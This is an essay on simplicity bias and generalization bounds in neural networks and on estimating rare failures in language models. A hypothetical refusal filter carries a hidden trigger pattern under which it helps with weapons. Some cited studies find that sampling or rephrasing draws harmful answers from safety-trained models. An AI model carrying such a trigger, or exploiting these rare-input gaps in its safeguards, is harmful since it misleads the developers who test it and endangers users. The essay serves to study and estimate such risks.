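# Simplicity bias and how neural networks behave on rare and out-of-distribution inputs

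## The argument from simplicity to trust

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Simplicity bias is the tendency of a network, whether its weights are random or trained, to compute functions with short descriptions. Researchers became interested in it because it might explain why networks do well on new examples. Teney, Jiang and colleagues, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, describe it as "widely regarded as key" to the success of neural architectures.

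Some people also draw a conclusion about safety from simplicity bias, which is that a network that has behaved well so far will probably behave well on odd inputs too. They reason that training steers away from complicated functions, and that a network that behaved well everywhere except on a few odd inputs would have to compute a more complicated function than one that behaved well on every input.

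The problem this is meant to solve is a practical one. A developer has a network that has passed every test, and users are about to send it inputs of kinds that no test contained. Why expect it to behave? For a widely used product even a tiny failure rate matters. At OpenAI's developer conference in September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the figure of 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Suppose each of them sends one query a week (surely too few) and the system fails badly on one query in 100 million:

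1,200,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 12 failures a week.

Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss a failure rate that low. A million test queries, sampled from the same stream as the users' queries, would have about a 1% chance of producing a failure. For a 95% chance, the developer would need roughly 300 million queries, and someone or something would have to check all the answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to avoid this problem by calculating the probability of a catastrophic failure from the algorithm the network has learned, without waiting for a failure to appear in a sample. The argument from simplicity is also meant to get past the limits of sampling, but it takes much less work. It relies on a general fact about trained networks, so nobody has to look inside the particular one.

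### Rare inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

Statisticians treat a network's training examples as samples from a probability distribution over possible inputs, called the training distribution. A rare input is one that this distribution produces so seldom that the training set has few or no examples like it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution, which may produce inputs that the training distribution cannot.

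Suppose a network reads road signs from the pictures of an ordinary dashboard camera. A stop sign half covered by a wasps' nest is a rare input. The camera could have photographed one during data collection, and perhaps would have with a thousand times as much driving. If the manufacturer then swaps the camera for a thermal one, every picture the network receives is OOD, even those of clean stop signs, so OOD inputs needn't be uncommon. More data from the old camera would help with the wasps' nest but might not help with the thermal pictures at all.

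The distinction between rare and OOD inputs matters because most of the theory covers only inputs from the training distribution. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, set up the standard problem, in which training examples are drawn independently from a distribution, test examples come from the same distribution, and a network generalizes well if it makes few errors on the test examples. This framework includes rare inputs, though they contribute almost nothing to the average error, and excludes OOD inputs. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, names the single-distribution assumption as a limitation of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning on neural networks, because it makes the theory hard to apply once the inputs change.

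### Networks as functions

Once training has fixed a network's weights, they determine a function that gives a definite output for every input. Different weights can give the same function, so it is often easier to consider the function and ignore the weights.

The training data alone don't determine how a network will answer on inputs it hasn't seen. Mingard and colleagues work through a case small enough to count. The inputs are the 128 possible strings of seven bits, and a function assigns each string a 0 or a 1, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸). If a network trains on 64 of the strings and gets them all right, its answers on the other 64 could still be anything, so 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit the training data perfectly. Exactly one of them is right on every string. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit would, on average, get half of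 the remaining strings right. Networks often do a good deal better, so something besides the data must affect which function they learn. Researchers call this inductive bias, and simplicity bias is one candidate for what it consists of.

One convention in this work is easy to overlook. For realistic inputs nobody can list every possible case, so Mingard and colleagues identify a function by its outputs on the training set and the test set together. Two networks that agree on all of those inputs count as the same function, whatever they do elsewhere. That is harmless if the aim is to explain test accuracy. For someone worried about a rare input it is less harmless, since the two networks might differ on exactly that input. (In the seven-bit case the problem doesn't arise, because the training and test sets between them cover all 128 strings.)

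### Priors, posteriors and description length

To say that a network is biased towards some functions, one needs probabilities for functions. Choose the weights at random, as engineers do before training starts, and look at which function comes out. The probability of getting function f this way is its prior probability, P(f). After training on a set of examples S, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over functions that remains once the prior takes account of the data:

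P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S).

If the network has to get every training example right, P(S | f) is 1 for a function that fits all the examples and 0 for one that misses any. The update then sets the probability of every function that makes a mistake to 0 and scales up the rest by the same factor, so that they sum to 1. If f and g both fit the data and f was a thousand times as probable as g before the update, f is still a thousand times as probable afterwards.

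Real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on a batch of examples. It doesn't cross out functions, so treating the result as a draw from the posterior is an approximation, though Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that it holds to first order across many data sets and network designs.

Simplicity also needs a measure, and the usual one is Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A one-line program can produce a string of a million zeros, since it only has to specify the digit and the number of repeats. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole record, which takes about a million bits. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer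 than one string in a thousand can have a program that saves more than ten bits.

The same measure works for functions on a finite set of inputs. If the function's outputs are written as one string, with the inputs taken in a fixed order, the function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces that string. A function that always outputs 0 is about as simple as a function can be.

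The value of K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every object. No algorithm can compute K in general, so experimenters use stand-ins. Mingard and colleagues use a Lempel-Ziv measure, which scores a string by how much repetition a compression method finds in it.

A simplicity prior is a distribution that gives each simple function more probability than each complex one. In an idealized version, every extra bit of description halves a function's probability, so P(f) is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the function's description length in bits. A function that takes 20 more bits to describe than another is about a million times less probable.

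### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument from simplicity to trust runs as follows.

1. Training favours simple functions.
2. A function that misbehaves only on rare inputs is more complex than one that does not misbehave at all.
3. A function that misbehaves only on rare inputs therefore gets negligible probability.
4. The simplest function that fits the training data is the one the designers wanted.

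If all four hold, a network that fits its training data very probably computes the function its designers intended, and it will also do what they wanted on the wasps' nest. "Misbehaves" here means "gives an output that the designers would reject."

A short forum post, *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, illustrates the core of this argument with an example. Some years from now, a user tells Siri, Apple's voice assistant, "tell me a story". Siri could copy a story from the internet, or it could kidnap a great author and force them to write one. If this request never came up in training, some settings of the weights fit all the training data and lead to the copied story, while others fit the data equally well and lead to the kidnapping. The post predicts that training will strongly favour the copied story, because explicit instructions for copying take far fewer characters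 than explicit instructions for a kidnapping.

The post offers this as a plausible guess without trying to justify it. It also acknowledges that the words "tell me a story" are equally long whichever plan they trigger, so the two plans might have equally long descriptions in a language that Siri already understands. A commenter raised a related worry that an agent that does a task is sometimes simple to build even when its behavior would be complicated to explain. The post's author replied that a short, precise description of such an agent is already a short program for the task. That seems right as a point about Kolmogorov complexity, but it is not obviously reassuring, because it means that elaborate behavior can have a short description, and the example relied on the kidnapping having a long one.

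The claim that training favours simple functions is empirical, and most experiments on simplicity bias address it. *A brief note on simplicity bias*, another forum post, distinguishes the claim that any given simple function is more probable than any given complex one from a claim about the complexity of the function that training produces. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because there may be vastly more complex functions than simple ones.

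The premise about negligible probability has the same ambiguity. It could mean that each flawed function is very improbable, or that their combined probability is very low. Trust requires the second, stronger reading, since a developer doesn't much care which flaw the network has.

The premise that rare misbehaviour makes a function more complex is intuitive. One can describe the flawed function by describing the good one, then adding where the flawed one differs and what it does there, which takes extra bits. But this argument assumes, without showing, that the shortest description of the flawed function includes a description of the good one. It also doesn't establish how many extra bits are needed. Depending on that number, the flawed function could be a thousand times less probable than the good one under a simplicity prior, or only three times less probable.

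The last premise, about what the designers wanted, differs from the others because a network could have a very strong simplicity bias and still learn a simple function that nobody asked for. The optimistic view is that the processes behind real-world data are simple, so the simplest fit tends to be the true one. Teney and colleagues note that the theoretical support for this view makes simplicity a good choice on average, but not necessarily the best one for a given task. They list shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere, among the situations where simplicity bias is known to do harm.

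The argument also gets some of its credibility from Occam bounds, theorems that put an upper limit on a function's average error based on its training error, its prior probability and the number of training examples.

### A filter with one exception

A made-up example helps distinguish the premises. A company uses a classifier to decide which requests its chatbot should refuse. The classifier receives each request as 40 yes/no features, the first of which records whether the request asks for help building a weapon. The designers want the chatbot to refuse exactly those requests. The "plain filter" is the function that does this. It outputs "refuse" if the first feature is "yes" and "answer" otherwise.

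The exception filter follows the same rule except when the next 27 features match one particular pattern. It then gives the opposite answer, helping with the weapon and refusing the harmless request. Like the plain filter, it ignores the remaining 12 features.

Suppose the 27 features behave like independent fair coin flips. The pattern then appears on average once in 2²⁷ (134,217,728) requests. With 1.2 billion requests a week, the exception filter would give about nine wrong answers a week, close to the figure for ChatGPT above. Of the 2⁴⁰ possible inputs (about 1.1 trillion), 8,192 belong to the exception.

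Suppose the training set contains a million requests with correct labels. The chance that at least one of them matches the pattern is about 0.7%. In the other 99.3% of cases, both filters fit the training data perfectly, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability the same as in the prior. If the plain filter is more probable after training, that is entirely because of the prior, and how much more probable it is depends on how many extra bits it takes to describe the pattern and the reversal.

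The pattern could also be OOD. Suppose it requires two features that never occur together in the training distribution, such as a request being in Icelandic and more than ten thousand words long, because the company collected no long texts in Icelandic. The two filters would then behave identically on any training set from that distribution, however large. Their behavior would differ only once users began to send such requests, and the exception might then come up every day.

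## What generalization bounds say about inputs that seldom occur

Occam bounds are the part of the argument from simplicity that has a proof. The proof is short, and working through it makes it fairly easy to see what the bounds cover. *Occam's Razor*, a 1987 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, introduced the argument by counting the functions that have short descriptions. The version below uses a prior over functions instead of a count, but the reasoning is much the same.

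### Deriving the Occam bound

Suppose the m training examples are independent draws from one distribution. Let ε be a function's true error, the probability that it gives a wrong answer on a fresh input from that distribution. The chance that the function gets all m training examples right is

(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ exp(−εm).

If somebody had picked the function before seeing the data, its score on the data would be enough to judge its true error. A function with a true error of 1% has at most a 0.0045% chance of getting all 1,000 examples right, so a perfect score would be strong evidence against an error that high.

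Training picks the function after seeing the data, though, and from a huge number of candidates. Among enough bad functions, some will fit every example by luck. The proof handles this with a budget for bad luck. Before the data arrive, choose a total risk δ of a misleading result (say 1%) and a prior P over functions, and give each function h the share δ × P(h). Then define a threshold for each function:

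ε(h) = (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / m.

If a function h has a true error above its threshold ε(h), the chance that it fits all m training examples is less than exp(−ε(h) × m), which equals δ × P(h). The prior probabilities P(h) add up to at most 1, so the chance that at least one function above its threshold fits every example is at most δ. With confidence 1 − δ, then, the function that training picks has a true error of at most ε(h) if it makes no training errors.

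For a function with a K-bit description and a prior probability of 2⁻ᴷ, the bound becomes

(K ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / m.

(No description may be the beginning of another, so the probabilities add up to at most 1.) If the function makes some training errors, a similar argument limits its true error to the training error plus √((K ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / 2m), which shrinks more slowly as m grows.

The derivation doesn't assume that simple functions are more often correct. It works for any prior that doesn't depend on the data, and a prior that favored strange functions would give them the best guarantees. Whether such theorems justify a preference for simple functions is disputed. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that the classical theorems justify only a preference for simple classes of functions.

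If every function in a class has the same prior probability, ln 1/P(h) is the logarithm of the size of the class. Mingard and colleagues tested this case on their seven-bit strings, using a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit 100 training strings and whose complexity is below a chosen limit. The learner's error grew linearly with the limit, as the bound does. With no limit there are 2¹²⁸ functions, and at δ = 0.01 the bound is 0.93. Guessing would give an error of 0.5, so the bound is worthless (statisticians call it vacuous).

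### The PAC-Bayes form

A PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") covers a whole distribution Q over functions, such as the posterior after training. In place of ln 1/P(h) it has the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from the prior:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) × ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

With confidence 1 − δ, the true error of a function drawn from Q is, on average, at most

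average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m).

If every function in Q fits all the training data, one can drop the square root and use (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m. When Q puts all its probability on one function h, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)), so the bound becomes the Occam bound with a slightly larger logarithm.

The posterior from Bayes' rule has a KL divergence from the prior of ln 1/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit the training set S. Mingard and colleagues use a closely related bound and interpret P(S) as the chance that a network with random weights gets the whole training set right. Even if that chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a million examples, the bound on the average error is only about 0.7%.

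PAC-Bayes bounds average over functions as well as over inputs. If the average error is 0.0007, the posterior could still assign a probability of 0.14% to functions that are wrong half the time, and a developer who trains one network could draw one of those functions.

### What the bound leaves open in a rare region

Take a function with a description of a million bits that fits a billion examples perfectly, with δ = 0.01. The bound is

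(1,000,000 × 0.693 + 4.6) / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0007.

An error below 0.07% is an average over the training distribution. If a region of inputs has a total probability below 0.0007, the function could be wrong on essentially all new inputs from that region without violating the bound. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, an error of 0.0007 would mean about 1.7 million wrong answers a day, and they could all concern the same subject.

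To get a limit on the error within a region of probability p, divide the bound by p:

error within the region ≤ (K ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / (m × p).

The product m × p is the expected number of training examples from the region. The theorem therefore requires as many examples from the region as it would if the developer had trained and tested on that region alone, and examples from elsewhere do not contribute to the guarantee.

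To guarantee an error of at most 10% within the region, with 99% confidence, a developer needs roughly this many examples in total:

| Probability of the region | Function of a million bits | Function of zero bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 billion | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 7 trillion | 46 million |
| 1 in a billion | 7 quadrillion | 46 billion |

The middle column is pessimistic for most functions. Suppose a function gives wrong outputs on a region of probability 0.0007, chosen before the data is collected. A billion training examples would include about 700,000 from that region, and the function would get them wrong. To reach the error rate the bound allows, training would have to find a function that is right on those 700,000 examples but wrong on other inputs like them, which is closer to memorizing the examples than to learning an exception. Most of the bound's size comes from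 allowing for that possibility.

The zero-bit column describes a function chosen before seeing any data, so its floor of about 4.6/m comes from sampling alone. If a region has probability 1/m, there is a 37% chance that no training example falls in it. When none does, two functions that differ only in that region fit the data equally well, and no theorem based on the fit to the data can distinguish them.

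The two filters from the made-up chatbot company are in this position. There were a million training examples, and the exception pattern had a probability of 1 in 134 million. Even at zero bits, the Occam bound is 4.6 in a million, about 600 times the probability of the pattern. If the exception filter takes a few dozen more bits to describe, its bound is slightly worse, but both bounds are far above the filters' actual error rates. A short description therefore doesn't help the developers use the bound to rule out the exception. Simplicity could rule out the exception only through its prior probability, which is just a bookkeeping device in the theorem.

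### Bounds for language models

Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the classical bounds become vacuous for modern networks because these networks can express so many functions. The way around this is to compress the trained network and use the size of the compressed file as K. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used this method to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters.

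Their bound limits the average log loss on the next token (a word or piece of a word). Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, uniform guessing has a log loss of 15.6 bits per token. A bound must be lower than that to be informative, which isn't a demanding standard.

The proof requires the loss to have an upper limit, but log loss has none, because a model can give a token a probability close to 0. Lotfi and colleagues solved this with prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If the uniform distribution has a weight of 10%, the loss on any token in GPT-2's vocabulary is at most about 19 bits. To make the compressed file small enough, they trained the network through a much smaller set of parameters, a method they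 call SubLoRA. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds.

A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, listed the drawbacks of the earlier approach. Its bounds were vacuous for larger models, the heavily compressed models wrote poor text, and m was the number of documents, though each document contains many tokens. How much the last point matters is clear from an invented example. A model has 70 billion weights, stored at 2 bits each, and trained on 2 trillion tokens in 2 billion documents. The model makes some errors, so the square-root version of the Occam bound applies. Counting documents, the gap between the training error and the true error is at most

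√(140 billion × 0.693 / 4 billion) ≈ 4.9,

which is vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 1. Counting tokens as if they were independent, the gap is at most 0.16.

Tokens in a document aren't independent, so the 2024 work relies on martingales, sequences whose expected next value, given everything so far, is the current value. The difference between a token's actual loss and its expected loss given the preceding text averages out to zero, and sums of these differences can be bounded nearly as tightly as sums of independent errors. With milder compression, this gave non-vacuous bounds for models that people use in practice, as large as LLaMA2-70B. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) refined the martingale approach and found that the bound on the generalization gap shrinks as models grow, as long as the training data grow in proportion.

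These results are valuable as explanations of why language models do more than memorize, but they guarantee very little about rare inputs. The guarantee applies to the compressed model, and the original could behave differently on the inputs nobody checked. A martingale argument limits the expected loss on the next token after passages in the training text, so covering new passages requires a further argument. Rare failures also barely change the average log loss. If the loss reached its 19-bit cap on one token in a million, the average would rise by about 0.00002 bits per token.

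### When the distribution changes

So far every input has come from the training distribution. If users send the same kinds of inputs in different proportions, and no kind becomes more than c times as common as it was in training, the error is at most c times the original error. For the million-bit function above and c = 1,000, the bound on the error rises from 0.0007 to 0.7. If users send a kind of input that could never occur in training, c is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

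Ben-David, Blitzer and co-authors (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, gave the best-known bound for this situation, in which a network learns on a source distribution and then faces a target distribution. For a function h from a class H that gives yes/no answers,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

Two functions in H may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs. The term ½d is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of functions in H. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single function in H achieves.

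To prove the bound, let h* be the function that achieves λ. On the target, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its target error is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

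A developer can estimate the source error from ordinary labelled test data. Estimating ½d requires inputs from the target distribution, but not their labels. Estimating λ requires the labels too, because it depends on the correct answers for those inputs. Developers usually have no target data before deployment, so they can't estimate ½d or λ.

In the Icelandic version of the filter example, suppose that the long requests missing from training make up 2% of what users send. The plain filter is right everywhere, so λ = 0. The two filters never disagree on the source and disagree on 2% of the target, so ½d is at least 0.02, which leaves room for exactly the failure in question. With a large network, ½d is much worse. For the road-sign network whose camera changed to a thermal one, a flexible enough class contains two functions that agree on every ordinary picture and disagree on every thermal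 one. Then ½d = 1, and the bound is vacuous even if the network reads thermal pictures perfectly. (Some theorems avoid the assumption of a single distribution altogether, but they limit different quantities.)

### Estimating rare failures directly

Another approach is to give up on a guarantee from the training data and instead estimate the probability of a particular failure with fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. Ordinary sampling needs about 100/p samples to estimate a probability p to within 10%. For a probability of one in a billion, that is 10¹¹ samples, the same number that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives.

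In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating such probabilities with relatively few model calls. They used small transformers (the usual design for language models) with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or random English words. The rare event was the model giving a particular token as its top prediction. They ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to get reference probabilities and chose 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was then limited to only 65,536 model calls.

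Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered distribution in which the event is more common, then weight each hit to correct for the change. If an input is a thousand times as probable under the altered distribution, a hit on it counts for a thousandth. Both methods build the altered distribution from gradients, which indicate which input tokens would raise the target token's score.

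A different method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), builds synthetic activations instead of searching for inputs that produce the target token. It records the network's activations just before the output layer for 65,536 real samples, splits each one into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and QLD counts how many of them would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent but only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

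Importance sampling did best, QLD came next, and fitting a bell curve to the scores hardly beat guessing a constant. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same benchmark and found problems with the two best methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no hits and so gave an estimate of exactly 0. Wu and Hilton's scoring couldn't handle zeros, so they had adjusted every method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

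Parulekar and Liu's own method uses multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of common ones. The exception filter shows how much sampling this can save. A request's score is the number of the 27 pattern features it matches, in order, before the first mismatch. Half of all requests match the first feature, half of those also match the second, and each later feature halves the number again. A sampler that draws 1,000 fresh requests at each of the 27 levels uses 27,000 requests and estimates the pattern's probability with a standard error of about 16%. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 billion requests for the same precision. On the benchmark, the splitting method was less biased than QLD, though its errors varied more from token to token. QLD still did better under scoring rules that penalize underestimates heavily.

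Wu and Hilton considered only rare inputs to a model that always gives its top answer. Deployed models usually generate their words partly at random, so even a common request can lead to a rare failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five fairly small safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely next token. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

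They estimated such probabilities by pushing the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, sampling from this unsafe version and reweighting the results, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They also had another model rephrase the requests without trying to trick the target. In one case, this raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A low failure rate on one request is therefore weak evidence about another request with the same meaning, which gives less reason to expect that failure rates can be extrapolated to unfamiliar inputs.

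Later work in 2026 estimated the probabilities of even rarer events. Yang and colleagues adjust the model's weights until the rare event becomes common, then reweight the samples to correct for the change. They tested this on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, mostly on whether a particular token appears in the output, because they could check those probabilities independently. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. They report that the method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores outputs through a chain of small changes, found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. Their method pauses generation at intervals, copies the partial answers that look most likely to end badly, drops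 some of the others, and reweights the answers so that the estimate stays correct on average.

An estimator can be correct on average and still be far off in every run. For example, it could return 0 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and a thousand times the true probability in the remaining run. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with reweighting. If the altered model never produces one of the ways the failure can happen, the sampled weights can look stable even though the estimate is far too low.

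Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures on untested queries. For each test query, they measured an elicitation probability p, the chance that the query produces a particular bad behavior. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p), because extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) suggests that the highest scores on this scale grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

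Most of their tests concerned instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 1,000 test queries and up to 90,000 simulated deployment queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these last two figures describe the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

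The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues say they didn't study shifts between the two. They also assume that failures lie at the far end of a scale that also includes ordinary queries. That seems reasonable for refusals, where a model can be more or less close to complying, but it fails for the exception filter. Every query outside the pattern has an elicitation probability of 0, so the ten highest scores would almost certainly all come from such queries, and no line could be fitted to them and extrapolated.

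Most of these methods need some guide towards the failure. Importance sampling needs a way to move towards it, and splitting needs a score that rises on the way there. The exception filter's answers provide neither, because a request that matches 26 of the 27 features gets the normal answer. The score in the splitting example came from someone who already knew the pattern. A network that computes the pattern might have partial matches in its activations, which a method that inspects the activations could use, but this isn't guaranteed.

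Wu and Hilton give an example in which it is easy to estimate an output's probability even though nobody can find an input that produces it. The model in their example outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input (a scrambled code designed to be irreversible), and one can estimate the probability of a chosen output by treating the hash as random. Similarly, someone who could read the exception filter's rule from its weights could multiply 27 halves to get a probability of 1 in 134,217,728, without any sampling. Wu and Hilton also point out that one could apply such methods to an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, which would turn OOD inputs into rare ones.

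The Alignment Research Center has since done a sample-free calculation of this general kind for simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) tracks how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic type of neural network, to estimate the network's average output with less computation than sampling. The networks are very wide and have random weights, so they haven't learned a rule or any exceptions to it.

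## Whether a theorem supports preferring simple functions

After a million training examples, the Occam bound can't distinguish the plain filter from the exception filter. Anyone who trusts the plain filter more must have given it a higher prior probability, and needs a reason for doing so. The usual reason is Occam's razor, and people often suggest that learning theorists have proved it. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the theorists proved something different.

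### Simple classes and simple functions

Classical learning theory is about the capacity of a class of functions, roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. For yes/no functions, the usual measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side have a VC dimension of 3, because they can produce all eight labelings of three points in a triangle but cannot produce all sixteen labelings of any set of four points.

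The central theorem of the field says that a class of functions has a finite VC dimension if and only if enough examples will bring the training error close to the true error for every function in the class at once, whatever the distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues derive two norms from this work, neither of which assumes that the world is simple. The first is that a learning algorithm is guaranteed a small gap between training error and true error only if its class is simple. The second is that an algorithm with a complex class must accept some training errors in exchange for a function from a simpler subclass.

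Both norms are about classes, and a simple class can consist of very complicated functions. Suppose someone fills 1,000 tables with coin flips before the training data arrive, and each table gives an answer to all 2⁴⁰ possible requests in the filter example. Almost certainly, each table takes about a trillion bits to describe. If one of them fits a million training examples, its true error is, with 99% confidence, at most

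(ln 1,000 + ln 100) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000115.

The 1,000 shortest programs would get the same guarantee as any other class of 1,000 functions, because the proof uses only the number of functions. Simple functions do tend to form small classes, because there are few short descriptions.

A class of functions can also look simple and have infinite capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single adjustable number, α. A point is labeled "yes" if the curve is positive there and "no" if it is negative. Setting α to 1011π labels the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 "no", "yes" and "no", because sin(101.1π), sin(10.11π) and sin(1.011π) are negative, positive and negative. The same method works for any number of points in this sequence, with α equal to π times the sum of 1 and 10ⁱ for each i-th point that should be labeled "no". The VC dimension is therefore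 infinite, which is a problem for measuring simplicity by counting parameters. It is less of a problem for description length, because α needs another digit for each additional point and so takes more bits to describe.

Deep networks seem to do well without following either norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues randomly labeled the images in a standard data set, and ordinary networks still fit the labels almost perfectly. So the class of functions that training can reach is not simple. With the correct labels, the same networks did well on new images, even without the usual techniques for discouraging complicated fits.

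The newer explanation is that training picks a simple function from the many that fit the training data perfectly. Here "simple" describes a single function, which might be smooth or have a short description. The classical theorem links capacity to generalization, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no similar theorem for properties like these. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like the application of a familiar principle.

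### The prior in the Occam bound

The Occam bound is arguably a theorem that supports preferring simple functions. It bounds the error of the specific function that training returns, and the bound is tighter when that function has a shorter description. Wilson (2025) uses it in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* to argue that a function with low complexity that fits the data well is "guaranteed to generalize". In one of his examples, a network with millions of parameters classifies small photographs into ten categories. With at least 95% confidence, its error rate is at most 16.6%, compared with 90% for random guessing. Bounds of this type are also looser for a network that has memorized random labels than for one trained on real labels, because the memorizing network doesn't compress well.

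Sterkenburg and colleagues answer this objection in a footnote. The bounds depend on a prior and are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under that prior. The connection to generalization therefore depends on an assumption about the learning problem.

That seems only partly fair. Once a developer has trained a network and measured its compressed size, the bound holds for that network without assuming that photographs are simple, provided the examples are independent and from one distribution, and the compression scheme was chosen in advance. The assumption about photographs is needed to explain why a compressible fit existed, or to predict that the next problem will have one. So Wilson is right that a short function that fits plenty of data is reliable on average. But its guarantee comes from being on a short list that somebody wrote before seeing the data, and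 a function on any other list of the same length would have the same guarantee if it fit the data equally well.

Wilson acknowledges that a badly matched prior makes the bound looser but still valid. Suppose a developer deliberately favors the exception filter, giving it a prior probability of 1/2 and the plain filter 1/4, and both filters fit a million examples. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 5.3 errors per million requests for the exception filter and 6.0 for the plain one. Both bounds are correct, since the actual rates are about 0.007 per million for the exception filter and 0 for the plain one, but the exception filter has the better guarantee.

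Data can expose some bad priors. If the developer had put half the probability on one of the coin-flip tables, the first few examples would almost certainly have contradicted that table. The data don't expose the prior that favors the exception filter, because none of the million examples contradicts the filter.

### Simplicity in which language?

The perverse developer could even claim to be following Occam's razor, because switching programming languages can change a function's Kolmogorov complexity by far more than the difference in complexity between the two filters. Suppose every program in some odd language is either one short instruction that computes the exception filter or a 1,000-bit prefix followed by an ordinary program. This language can compute everything the ordinary one can, but the exception filter takes a few bits and the plain filter takes more than 1,000.

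In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) connects this problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or if it is blue and has not. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but if the next one is grue, it will be blue. Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the machine used to measure simplicity. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, a string of zeros followed by ones (like green emeralds followed by blue ones) is simpler than a string of only zeros. The exception filter is a kind of grue, since it agrees with the plain rule on everything in the training set.

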